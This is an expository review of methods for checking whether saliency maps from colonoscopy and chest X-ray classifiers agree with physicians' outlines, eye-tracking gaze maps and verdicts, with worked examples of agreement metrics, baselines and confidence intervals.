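Sometimes the evidence lies outside the lesion. *Differences in regions of interest to identify deeply invasive colorectal cancers* (2024) concerns cancers that have grown at least 1 mm into the layer beneath the bowel lining. They can spread to other parts of the body, but on the screen they resemble shallower cancers. Two expert endoscopists marked the region where they could diagnose deep growth, from signs including redness, easy bleeding, a swollen appearance and folds that converge on the lesion. In one protruding rectal cancer, they marked the sunken centre and the converging folds. An outline of the lesion would have included the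 raised tissue around the centre and left out the folds.

The choice of reference annotation can reverse the ranking of two saliency maps. Suppose a lesion covers 10,000 pixels and the experts mark 2,000 of them as the diagnostic region. A map that covers exactly the whole lesion has an IoU of 1 with the lesion outline and 0.2 with the diagnostic region. For a map that covers exactly the diagnostic region, the two scores are swapped.

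Marking a diagnostic region also takes more judgement than tracing an edge, because the physician must decide which signs count. Ali and colleagues note that even experts vary substantially when they classify the shape of a polyp, and there is little reason to expect them to agree more on which part of it reveals the diagnosis. The two experts in the study of deep cancers chose each region by consensus, which gives one reference per image but no record of where they initially disagreed. The study acknowledges that other experts may need to repeat the marking.

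### Eye movements

Drawing records what a physician decides to mark, while an eye tracker records where the eyes point as the physician works, without the physician having to explain anything. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to the next. Researchers call each rest a fixation.

To compare fixations with a saliency map, researchers first have to turn them into a map. Bernal, Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *WM-DOVA Maps for Accurate Polyp Highlighting in Colonoscopy*, did this in an early comparison of physicians with software. They worked with 22 physicians from two Dublin hospitals, whose experience ranged from no procedures at all to 20,000. The physicians watched 11 colonoscopy videos and looked for polyps. For each frame, Bernal and colleagues placed a Gaussian on every fixation, meaning a round blur that fades outwards from its centre, and averaged the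 blurs. Apart from a constant factor, the value of the gaze map at a point (x, y) is

s(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²] / 2σ²)

Here N is the number of fixations in the frame, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of fixation i, and σ sets the width of the blur. The map's values are high where many fixations fell close together.

The blur is necessary because the tracker's estimate of each position is slightly wrong. In *Enhancing colorectal polyp classification using gaze-based attention networks* (Guo, 2025), one senior endoscopist sorted 585 still images into three types of polyp while a tracker recorded 90 gaze positions per second. The endoscopist first looked at nine points on the screen to calibrate the tracker. To allow for the remaining error, Guo assumed a deviation of one degree of visual angle. This gave a σ of 17 pixels at 50 cm from the screen and 27 pixels at 80 cm, and Guo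 chose 30.

On the 27-inch screen in that study, 30 pixels is almost 1 cm. A blur of this width puts 39% of its total value within 30 pixels of its centre and 86% within 60 pixels. Even if the endoscopist looks at the exact centre of a round polyp 60 pixels across, 61% of the gaze map lies outside the polyp. A gaze map of a small polyp therefore cannot show whether the endoscopist was examining its surface or its border. A narrower blur would look more precise, but it would make the tracker's error look like detail.

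Researchers also have to decide whose gaze to use. Guo recorded one endoscopist, so the gaze maps may reflect personal habits. Bernal and colleagues combined the physicians into an "average expert" and an "average novice", divided at 100 procedures. Averaging reduces the influence of individual habits but can produce a pattern that nobody followed. If half the physicians look at the left edge of a polyp and half at the right, the average map has peaks at both edges, although each physician looked at only one.

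Bernal and colleagues compared the physicians' maps with those of software that searched each frame for the dark rim that often surrounds a polyp. They found no significant difference between the software's maps and those of the average expert or novice in how soon the peak first reached the polyp, how often it was on the polyp, or how much of the map's total value lay there. But all three measures compare each map with an ellipse drawn around the polyp, not with another map, so the software and the physicians could score equally well while highlighting opposite sides of the polyp. With only 11 videos, the tests could also have missed moderate differences.

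### Looking for a polyp and judging one

Where physicians look depends on their task. The physicians in Dublin had to find polyps, while Guo's endoscopist had to classify polyps that were already in the image. Endoscopists do both during a real colonoscopy, so a gaze recording of the whole examination mixes the two tasks.

The EYE-SIGHT trial, reported in 2026, shows how much searching differs from judging. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's article *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, the trial randomly assigned 400 patients at four Japanese institutions to colonoscopy with or without gaze feedback. The system divided the screen into a five-by-five grid. During withdrawal, the endoscopist heard a high tone while looking at any of the 16 outer segments and a low warning tone while looking at any of the nine inner ones. In the control group,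 the endoscopist heard a continuous tone that did not depend on gaze.

With feedback, endoscopists directed 33.7% of their gaze to the outer segments, compared with 25.8% without it. They found at least one adenoma in 53.3% of patients with feedback and 39.2% without, and the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy was 1.34 with feedback and 0.95 without. Withdrawal times were similar in both groups. The benefit was concentrated among endoscopists who had looked at the outer segments less than 26% of the time before the trial, which supports the idea that the change in gaze caused it. However, the endoscopists knew which group each patient was in, and the feedback did not increase detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions.

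An endoscopist who searches well looks often at the edge of the screen, where most of what appears is healthy bowel lining. To judge a polyp, the endoscopist usually moves it away from the edge and examines it closely. A gaze map from the search is a poor reference for a classifier that separates benign from premalignant polyps, because a saliency map could match it by highlighting places where the endoscopist looked and found nothing.

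Researchers who study how endoscopists search for polyps exclude the gaze recorded while they examine them. For *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) took recordings of 158 colonoscopies from an earlier trial of gaze feedback and cut the time endoscopists spent examining and treating polyps. In the remaining recordings, endoscopists who found an adenoma had spent more of their time looking at the bottom row of the screen (13.7% compared with 9.6%) and had moved their eyes in shorter steps. To validate a map from a characterisation model, researchers would instead need to keep the examination of the polyp and cut the search.

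### Verdicts on finished maps

A physician can also judge a saliency map directly. Hicks and colleagues asked medical doctors to assess different explanations of a polyp classifier, and endoscopists have judged the maps of CRCNet, a system that recognises colorectal cancer. This method is quick and well suited to testing whether physicians would find the maps convincing in practice. Physicians can also consider details that an overlap score does not capture, such as whether a highlight just outside the outline covers a meaningful fold or a patch of glare.

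A physician who is asked to judge a saliency map sees the highlighted region before examining the plain image. A red patch draws the eye, and someone who knows the signs of an adenoma can often find such a sign beneath it. The physician's verdict therefore does not show what they would have marked without the map. A high approval rate also means little unless the physicians would have rejected bad maps, which researchers can test by including some that are deliberately wrong.

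Many dataset outlines also involve a judgment of this kind. The experts who checked PolypGen and SUN started from an existing line or box, and they may have accepted borders they would have drawn differently. The high rejection rate in PolypGen suggests that its reviewers did not simply approve what they saw.

### Marks used in training

Comparing a saliency map with a physician's marks can test the map only if the two could have differed. If the model was trained on such marks, a match may show only that the training worked.

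In *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025) trained a segmentation network to make its outlines overlap the Kvasir-SEG masks as much as possible. On images outside the training set, the outlines reached a mean IoU of 0.80. Asare and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps, which fell on the polyps, and wrote that the maps "further validate the model's interpretability".

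The way they computed the maps made this result almost inevitable. Grad-CAM needs a single score to explain, but a segmentation network gives every pixel its own score. Asare and colleagues added up the scores of the pixels that the network itself had labelled as polyp. As they describe the network, its last step calculates each pixel's score from the final feature maps, with the same weights everywhere:

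score(i, j) = b + Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose the network labels m of the Z pixels as polyp. The gradient of the summed score with respect to feature map k is then wₖ in those m pixels and zero in all others. Grad-CAM averages the gradients and gets αₖ = (m/Z) · wₖ. With these weights, the saliency map becomes

L(i, j) = (m/Z) · max(0, score(i, j) − b)

The map consists of the network's own pixel scores, apart from the constant b, the scaling and the removal of negative values. It therefore repeats the segmentation in colour and falls on the polyp whenever the segmentation does. The IoU of 0.80 already showed that the network usually finds the polyp. The map doesn't show whether the network used the polyp's texture, its shadowed edge or something nearby to find it.

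Testing on new images rules out that the network merely memorised the training masks, but it does not remove the problem, because the new masks still mark what the network learned to mark. The problem was milder in the study of deep cancers, whose developers had used some endoscopists' regions in training. They compared maps and marks only on lesions outside the training set, but the classifier may still have learned from the earlier marks where experts tend to look. The dependence is more direct when training adjusts the map itself, as in Guo's classifier, which learned to make its maps resemble the endoscopist's gaze.

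If a classifier learns only from labels, its saliency maps could highlight any part of the image, so a match with a physician's outline gives new information about where they fall. But if researchers try several layers or thresholds, keep the one whose maps best fit the outlines, and report the fit on the same images, the comparison is no longer independent, because they used the outlines to choose the maps.

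## How agreement is measured

A small example helps compare the scores researchers use to measure agreement between a saliency map and a physician's marks. The image has 100 cells, in 10 rows and 10 columns. The physician outlines a polyp of 12 cells, in rows 4 to 6 and columns 5 to 8. A threshold keeps the 20 cells with the highest saliency values, which fill rows 3 to 6 and columns 3 to 7. The two regions share 9 cells.

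### Overlap between two regions

Let M be the polyp's cells and H the highlighted cells, so that |M| = 12 and |H| = 20. H ∩ M is the set of cells they share, and H ∪ M is the set of cells in either. The most common score is IoU:

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M| = 9 / (20 + 12 − 9) = 0.39

The Dice score of the same two regions is

Dice = 2|H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|) = 18 / 32 = 0.56

Dice is higher than IoU for every partial overlap, so readers cannot compare a Dice score from one study with an IoU from another without converting one of them. For a single image, Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so two maps of the same image always rank in the same order on both scores. Averages over several images can rank differently. For example, a method with an IoU of 1 on one image and 0 on another averages 0.5 on both scores. A method with an IoU of 0.45 on each image has a lower average IoU but a higher average Dice,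 0.62.

Neither score separates a map that spills over the polyp's edge from a map that covers too little of the polyp. A map of only five cells, all of them on the polyp, has an IoU of 5/12, or 0.42. That is almost the same as the 0.39 in the example, where 11 highlighted cells lie outside the polyp. Two simpler fractions keep these errors apart:

Share of the map on the polyp, by area = |H ∩ M| / |H| = 9 / 20 = 45%

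Share of the polyp covered = |H ∩ M| / |M| = 9 / 12 = 75%

Thijssen and colleagues used both, but reported the percentage of the polyp left uncovered, which would be 25% here. Low coverage of the polyp is not necessarily a fault, since the diagnosis may depend on only a small patch of its surface.

Researchers can also calculate the share of the map on the polyp by value, without a threshold. They add up the map's values L(i, j) inside the mask and divide by the total for the picture:

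Share of the map on the polyp, by value = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ in M L(i, j) / Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ L(i, j)

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco call this "energy in mask". Suppose the 10 highest cells in the example have a value of 0.9, the next 10 have 0.5, the next 20 have 0.2 and the remaining 60 have 0.05. The polyp covers 8, 1, 3 and 0 cells of these groups, respectively. The values on the polyp add up to 8.3 out of a total of 21, or 40%. The 60 weakest cells would look plain blue on the screen, yet they make up a seventh of the total. Min-max rescaling subtracts 0.05 from every cell, which reduces those 60 cells to zero and raises the polyp's share to 48%. Researchers who report this score therefore have to say how they rescaled the maps.

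### The highest point and the centre

The peak test uses only the map's highest point. For N pictures, the hit rate is

hit rate = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if the highest point of map i lies inside the mask and 0 if it does not. Bernal and colleagues used a version of this test on polyps in 2015, and it remains common. *ReViT-RF* (2026), which presents a classifier for lung tumours, pairs it with IoU to assess "the reliability of the Grad-CAM explanations", although both scores only compare locations.

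The peak test needs no threshold, and it does not penalise a map for highlighting only part of a polyp. But it uses only the highest cell in the map. In the example, two of the 10 highest cells lie off the polyp. If either is slightly higher than the other nine, the map fails, even though eight of the 10 are on the polyp. A map also passes if its highest cell is on the polyp but a large patch of bowel wall scores almost as high.

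Coarse maps can also fail the peak test on a small polyp because their peaks can fall in only a few places. Bilinear interpolation never produces a value above the highest in the original grid, so the peak of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a grid cell, or within a pixel of it. A 7 × 7 grid has only 49 such centres, 32 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. If a round polyp 40 pixels across sits midway between four of them, the nearest centres are about 23 pixels from the middle of the polyp, outside its 20-pixel radius, so every such map fails the test on that polyp, whatever part of the image the model used.

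Overlap scores and the peak test also treat a near miss like a highlight on the far side of the picture. Centre distance avoids this by measuring how far apart the middles of the two regions are. The middle of the map is its centre of mass, the average position of its cells weighted by their values:

c = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ L(i, j) · (i, j) / Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ L(i, j)

If the 20 highlighted cells in the example count equally, the map's centre is at row 4.5 and column 5. The polyp's centre is at row 5 and column 6.5, so the distance between them is √(0.5² + 1.5²), or about 1.6 cells. Researchers usually divide this distance by the image's size so they can compare images of different resolutions.

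The distance between centres can be small even when the map and the polyp do not overlap. Two red patches on opposite sides of a polyp have their joint centre in the middle of the polyp, as does a red ring around it. A map with the same value everywhere has its centre in the middle of the picture. In the example, that point is 1.1 cells from the polyp's centre, closer than the saliency map's centre.

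### Moving the threshold

IoU, Dice and the two shares by area all depend on the threshold. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to the same map.

| Cells kept | Cells on the polyp | IoU | Dice | Share of the map on the polyp | Share of the polyp covered | Best possible IoU | IoU of random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 80% | 67% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
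| 20 | 9 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 45% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The IoU nearly doubles from the loosest threshold to the strictest, although the model and the map stay the same. The highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. With 20 cells kept, even a map that covers the whole 12-cell polyp can score at most 12/20, or 0.60. With 40 cells kept, the map reaches its maximum of 12/40, or 0.30, but this is still the lowest IoU of the three thresholds.

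The last column estimates the score for cells scattered at random over the picture. If the map covers a fraction h of the picture and the polyp a fraction m, they share a fraction hm on average, and the IoU is about

hm / (h + m − hm)

For h = 0.20 and m = 0.12, this gives 0.024/0.296, or 0.08.

One way to set the threshold is to tune it for the best agreement with the physicians' outlines. This gives every saliency method a fair chance, but the scores must then come from images not used for tuning. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, used one set of X-rays to find the threshold that gave the highest mean IoU for each type of abnormality, and reported results on another set.

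Agreement can also be measured across all thresholds. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used score of this kind, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Applied to a mask, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cell on the polyp has a higher value than a randomly chosen cell off it, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. The map in the example has an AUC of 0.93, although its IoU is only 0.39. The AUC is high because most cells off the polyp are far away and pale, so they easily rank below those on the polyp, and the few strong cells beside the polyp hardly lower the score.

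### Polyp size and central framing

Almost every score is higher for a larger polyp. For a random map, the chance that the peak lands on the polyp and the expected share of the map on the polyp both equal the polyp's share of the picture, which is 3% for a polyp of 3 cells, 12% for the polyp in the example and 30% for a polyp of 30 cells. If a map of 20 cells is placed at random, its IoU rises from 0.03 for the 3-cell polyp to 0.14 for the 30-cell polyp, and the best possible IoU rises from 0.15 to 0.67. A study of large polyps can therefore report better agreement than a study of small ones even if its model and saliency method are no better.

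A map that tends to highlight the middle of the image will often highlight the polyp, because endoscopists usually center a polyp before they save a picture. In the example, a block of 20 cells placed near the center, without using the image at all, scores as well as the saliency map or better. The block is four rows high and five columns wide, so it must sit half a column to the left or right of the center of the ten-column grid. On the left, it shares 9 cells with the polyp and has an IoU of 0.39, the same as the saliency map. On the right, it covers the whole polyp and has an IoU of 0.60, the highest possible for a block of 20 cells.

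Cropping increases both effects. Thijssen and colleagues describe software that automatically selected the central region of each training image, and they excluded 20 test images because the polyp was not visible in the cropped version. In the example, removing the outermost cells on each side leaves 64 cells and raises the polyp's share of the image from 12% to 19%. Cropping may well help the classifier, but it also makes a saliency map more likely to overlap the polyp by chance.

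### Scores for gaze maps

When the physician's reference is an eye-tracking record, there may be no outline for measuring overlap, but research on human vision offers other scores. In that field, a "saliency model" predicts where people will look in a picture. Bylinskii and colleagues compared eight ways to test such predictions, two of which suit comparing a classifier's saliency map with a physician's gaze.

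Correlation treats the saliency map P and the blurred gaze map Q as two lists of values, one per pixel, and measures how closely they rise and fall together:

CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ(P) · σ(Q))

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The result is 1 for a perfect linear match, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for exact opposites. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the result, so the rescaling that changed the share by value has no effect here. But a low correlation can mean that the saliency map highlights areas the physician did not look at or that it misses areas the physician did look at. The result also depends on the width of the blur used to turn fixations into a gaze map.

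Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixations themselves, without a blur. It expresses each value of the saliency map as a number of standard deviations above or below the map's mean, then averages these numbers over the N fixated points:

NSS = (1/N) Σₙ (P(xₙ, yₙ) − μ) / σ

In the example, the map's mean μ is 0.21 and its standard deviation σ is 0.27. A fixation on one of the highest cells scores 2.58, and a fixation on one of the weakest scores −0.60. If a physician makes three fixations on the highest cells and one on the weakest, the NSS is 1.79. An NSS of 0 means agreement is at chance level.

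NSS falls when a map highlights too much. If the second group of 10 cells had the value 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same four fixations would give an NSS of 1.33, because high values would be less unusual. A single measurement error of a few pixels can also change the score considerably by moving a fixation off a small highlight. This form of NSS counts every fixation equally, however long the physician looked.

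Bylinskii and colleagues calculated reference scores on 300 everyday photographs that 39 people had each viewed freely for two seconds.

| What serves as the prediction | Correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited number of observers | 1.00 | 3.29 |
| One observer | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| A fixed blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The gaze map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 |

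The scores are hard to interpret without the reference values in the table. An NSS of 0.9 is well above chance, but a blob that stays the same for every image does as well. A correlation of 0.5 is nearly as good as one human observer achieves when predicting where people look. These reference values apply to free viewing of photographs. A physician judging a polyp has a different task, so a colonoscopy study would need its own.

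The ranking also depends on the measure. A third measure scales each of two maps to a total of 1, then adds up their overlap. On this measure, the centre blob scored 0.45 and the single observer 0.38. One person makes four to six fixations in two seconds and so misses many places that others looked at, and these gaps lower the score sharply.

### Random maps, centre baselines and swapped outlines

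Readers also can't interpret an IoU of 0.39 for outlines without knowing what a map with no information about the model would score on the same images at the same threshold.

A random map shows how much of the score comes from the sizes of the polyp and the highlighted area. A centre baseline is a harder test because it also includes the effect of framing. A random map's peak fell on the polyp in 17% of Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco's 1,000 pictures, while a centred blob's peak did so in 48%.

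As a third comparison, researchers could score each saliency map against the outline from a different picture, much as Bylinskii and colleagues used gaze maps from other photographs. If the maps match the wrong outlines almost as well as the right ones, the agreement comes mainly from where polyps usually appear. This comparison uses real maps and outlines, so researchers don't have to choose the width of a blob. It would be misleading if the swapped polyps differed much in size, so they should be similar in area.

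Beating all three baselines shows that the maps respond to where the polyp is in the image. Testing whether they are as precise as they could be requires a comparison with another physician's annotations.

### A second physician and the chest X-ray benchmark

A second physician marks the same images without seeing the first physician's outlines, and researchers score these marks the same way as the saliency maps. The best-known study of this design, which a Stanford team published in 2022, used chest X-rays. Its benchmark, CheXlocalize, has outlines for ten findings, including an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue and medical devices such as tubes. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

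Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew a separate set and marked the single point that best represented each finding, which allowed a fair comparison with the peak test. The team then computed maps with seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. They turned the maps into regions using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates a map's values into a high and a low group.

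Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but still did worse than the radiologists. Its mean IoU was 24.0% lower across the ten findings (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five of the ten findings and significantly higher for two: collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its maps agreed less with the outlines when a finding was small, elongated or irregular in shape.

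The radiologists' own scores varied greatly between findings. Their highest mean IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2022) found a mean IoU of about 0.92 between radiologists who drew boxes around the heart and lungs, an easier task because those organs have familiar borders. No single number can therefore represent human agreement for all medical images.

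Later work on the same X-rays shows how much comparison with a second physician helps in interpreting a saliency map's hit rate. Wienholt and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a newer classifier and obtained a hit rate of 0.516 for consolidation, about the same as the 0.510 of the radiologists in the benchmark. For an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.376, far below the radiologists' 0.972. Averaged over all ten findings, the hit rate was 0.376 for Grad-CAM and 0.814 for the radiologists.

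That gap is larger than in the original benchmark, where the maps were averaged over several trained versions of a network. The Stanford team had found that averaging usually improved the match. A comparison with physicians therefore evaluates the classifier and the saliency method together, and either could be responsible for a low score. Wienholt and colleagues add that the heart is a difficult case partly because radiologists naturally outline the whole organ, while saliency maps tend to highlight only the edges that help the classifier decide.

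Wienholt and colleagues' results also depended on which cases they counted. Their classifier, MedicalPatchNet, scores each patch of an X-ray separately and averages the scores, so the patch scores form a saliency map. When they counted only findings that were present and highlighted by the map, Grad-CAM++ on a standard classifier had a higher mean IoU than MedicalPatchNet (0.238 against 0.168). When they also counted false alarms and missed findings, which have an IoU of 0, MedicalPatchNet had the higher mean (0.069 against 0.054).

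A colonoscopy frame without a polyp has no mask, so a study must either score every highlight in it as 0 or leave the frame out. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco excluded 125 PolypGen frames for this reason. Excluding them is sensible for measuring overlap with polyps, but the resulting score doesn't cover the saliency maps for false alarms.

### The search for an equivalent in endoscopy

Endoscopy still seems to lack a benchmark that scores saliency maps and a second physician's annotations against the same outlines. *Clinical Validation Benchmark Dataset and Expert Performance Baseline for Colorectal Polyp Localization* (Sánchez-Peralta, Glover and colleagues, 2023) provides one part of such a benchmark, an expert baseline for locating polyps, but it is meant for localization software, not for classifiers' saliency maps.

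Two studies from 2026 include several physicians but measure their agreement on something other than regions. One of them, *Automated AI-based Mayo Endoscopic Scoring for ulcerative colitis*, describes a model that grades bowel inflammation. It reports that Grad-CAM maps "consistently overlapped" with zones that reviewers had marked. Two reviewers agreed closely on whether the disease was in remission, with a kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect.) But that figure is based on their grades, so it does not show how closely two reviewers would have matched if both had marked the zones.

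*Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification* (2026) deals with ultrasound images taken from inside the airways. Three experts from two institutions independently sorted 3,131 images into categories. The study used these categories to assess whether the Grad-CAM maps highlighted relevant anatomy. All three experts agreed on 81.6% of the images, and at least two agreed on 96.7%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.529. Pairs of experts agreed about 87% of the time, and this kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when most images belong to one category. A high percentage of agreement between experts therefore needs a baseline for comparison, as a high hit rate does.

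### Several frames of one polyp

The margin of error in an agreement score is easy to underestimate with colonoscopy data. Frames of the same polyp share its size, shape, colour and often its position, so if the saliency map for one frame misses the polyp, the map for the next frame probably will too. Ten frames of one polyp therefore provide much less information than one frame from each of ten polyps.

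If every polyp has n frames, and the scores of two frames of the same polyp have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent frames by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Thijssen and colleagues had 2,133 images of 376 polyps, or about 5.7 per polyp. If ρ were 0.5, the factor would be 3.35. The images would then carry as much information as about 640 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval would be 1.8 times as wide as one calculated by treating all the images as independent. If ρ were 1, the 612 images in CVC-ClinicDB would carry no more information than one image of each of its 31 polyps.

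Thijssen and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated the accuracy of their classifiers. They used a cluster bootstrap, which works just as well for an agreement score:

1. Draw polyps at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include all the frames of each polyp drawn. A polyp drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the score on this new dataset.
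4. Repeat many times (5,000 in their study) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The study used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlation within a group, to test whether the map's position was associated with a correct diagnosis. Both analyses treated each polyp as a group. However, half of the 195 patients had more than one polyp, and polyps from one patient may also resemble each other because they share the same bowel, preparation and camera. Sampling whole patients instead of polyps would account for similarity both within each polyp and between polyps from the same patient.

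Bootstrapping by polyp corrects the margin of error, but polyps with more images still count more in the average. One of the study's two hospitals supplied up to nine images per polyp and the other supplied two. The second hospital had 44% of the polyps but only about 15% of the images, so a plain average over images would mostly describe the first hospital. Averaging over each polyp's images first, and then over polyps, gives every polyp the same weight.

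When comparing two saliency methods, it is best to calculate the difference in agreement for each image and then average the differences, because polyp size and framing are the same for both maps of an image. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco paired their comparisons this way. But their copies of the public datasets had no patient or sequence identifiers, so they had to resample individual images in the bootstrap, and they warn that their intervals may be too narrow.

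## What colonoscopy studies have found

Papers on polyp classifiers often show a few saliency maps that the researchers selected and describe what the maps seem to highlight, without measuring agreement with physicians. In other studies, physicians have judged the maps, or researchers have calculated how much the maps overlap with physicians' marks and whether the overlap is associated with a correct diagnosis.

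### A few selected maps

*PolypVision* contains one figure of Grad-CAM maps from a classifier that separates adenomas from hyperplastic polyps. It concludes in its abstract that the maps "confirm that the model attends to clinically relevant lesion features", and lists these features in the text as surface texture, lesion margins and pit patterns (the arrangement of gland openings on a polyp's surface). The project used masks from two public datasets for its segmentation model, but the paper does not report how much the maps overlap with those masks.

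The maps are also too coarse to support such specific claims. The classifier's last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, which cannot separate the pit pattern of a small polyp from its margin.

A figure of selected maps shows that good maps exist, but readers cannot tell from it how common they are. In Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco's pictures, a fixed blob in the centre had its peak on the polyp 48% of the time, so a page of selected examples could make even that blob look accurate. Selecting the pictures at random would help, but a dozen would still be a small sample. A method that hits the polyp in only 78% of pictures will hit it in all 12 about one time in 20.

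Gu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, took more care with the selection. They trained five classifiers to sort 5,000 images into ordinary polyps, dyed and lifted polyps, dyed resection margins, ulcerative colitis and normal bowel. For each classifier they picked 12 images that covered confident successes, false alarms, misses and borderline scores. Their dataset has no masks, so they could not calculate IoU. Instead they calculated two numbers for the map of every test image. One was normalised entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the map's total value in pixel i, and the map has n pixels, then

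entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

One measure of the saliency maps is 1 when every pixel has the same value and 0 when one pixel has all the value. The other is the share of the total value in the 10% of pixels with the highest values.

For the vision transformer, the average entropy was 0.850 when the classification was correct and 0.840 when it was wrong, and the highest-valued pixels held 71% and 73% of the total, respectively. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model's attention "remained focused on relevant stained tissue" in both cases. They infer that the classifiers confuse the two dyed classes because the classes look alike, not because the classifiers rely on the wrong part of the image.

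But neither number depends on where the highlight is. Moving it from the dyed tissue to a corner of the frame would leave both unchanged, so the claim about stained tissue rests on the selected pictures. The numbers are relevant to another claim *PolypVision* makes, that the maps scatter over other tissue when the classifier is wrong. Gu and colleagues found no such scattering across 500 test images, although their models made only about 20 errors each and performed a different task.

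### Endoscopists' verdicts on CRCNet

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation of a deep learning model for optical diagnosis*, avoided selection bias by checking a random sample of saliency maps. The maps came from CRCNet, a classifier they had trained on 464,105 images from 12,179 patients to separate colorectal cancer from benign disease and normal bowel. Five endoscopists, each with at least six years of experience and 1,000 colonoscopies, viewed 255 randomly selected images with their Grad-CAM maps. Zhou and colleagues report that the five agreed that 94.3% of the maps captured the malignant region (95% confidence interval 91.4% to 97.1%).

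The 94.3% may not be the share of maps that all five endoscopists accepted, since 240 of the 255 maps would be 94.1% and 241 would be 94.5%. It could be the average of the five endoscopists' separate acceptance rates, because 1,202 of 1,275 individual verdicts is 94.3%. In that case there were 73 rejections. If each rejection was of a different map, all five endoscopists accepted only 182 maps, or 71%. If the rejections were concentrated on the same few maps, the share could be as high as 94%.

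The endoscopists also gave their verdicts while looking at the map, which is a weaker test than comparing the map with an outline drawn beforehand. A verdict of "captured" can mean very different degrees of match. If a cancer fills 10% of the picture, a highlight that covers exactly the cancer has an IoU of 1, and one that also covers another 40% of the picture has an IoU of 0.2, but both capture the cancer.

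The acceptance rate also depends on how readily the endoscopists would have accepted a misplaced map. Suppose they accept every well-placed map and a fraction d of the misplaced ones. If a share q of all maps is well placed, the acceptance rate r is q + (1 − q)d, and therefore

q = (r − d) / (1 − d)

With r = 0.943, the share of well-placed maps is 94.3% if the endoscopists reject every misplaced map, 89% if they accept half of them, and 71.5% if they accept 80%. Zhou and colleagues do not report including any deliberately misplaced maps in the sample, so d is unknown.

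Yes-or-no verdicts can leave a lot of disagreement unrecorded. In another part of the study, the five endoscopists classified patients as having cancer or not, and were unanimous on 57% of the 363 patients at a specialist cancer hospital and 88% of the 271 at a general hospital. An endoscopist can accept a red patch without deciding where the cancer ends or whether the plain image would have led to the same diagnosis.

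Zhou and colleagues published the maps for all 36 patients whose cancer CRCNet missed. They caution that Grad-CAM works well only when the target fills a large part of the image, and they expect it to locate small tumours less accurately. The 94.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on polyps a few millimetres across.

### Doctors' choice between Grad-CAM and SHAP

Hicks and colleagues asked doctors whether they found Grad-CAM or SHAP maps more helpful. The 54 medical respondents came from eight countries, and their experience ranged from a few years to more than 50 years. For each of ten images, they saw the classifier's prediction and both maps, then chose one map. The classifier was right with high confidence on seven images, right with low confidence on one, and wrong with high confidence on two.

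When asked which method would be useful in clinical practice, 30 respondents chose Grad-CAM and three chose SHAP. Another 14 wanted both, four would have accepted either, and three wanted neither.

The respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, whether each method "frequently highlighted the correct area in the image". Respondents at all levels of experience generally rated Grad-CAM higher. Hicks and colleagues present the ratings as plots without averages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Each respondent rated each method once for all ten images together, so the ratings cannot show whether the maps seemed worse on the two errors. It is unclear what "correct area" means when the classifier is wrong. If it wrongly detects a polyp in a clean bowel, a faithful map highlights whatever caused the false alarm, and a doctor could reasonably rate that area as incorrect.

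Two statistics on the doctors' choices seem to conflict. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for many raters, was 0.049, or almost no agreement beyond chance. The intraclass correlation was 0.794, which Hicks and colleagues call fair. But 0.794 is the reliability of the average of all 54 respondents, and the value for a single respondent was only 0.067. The standard formula for averaging over raters connects the two:

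(54 × 0.067) / (1 + 53 × 0.067) = 0.79

One doctor's choice on an image is therefore a very poor predictor of another's, even though the average over 54 doctors is fairly stable.

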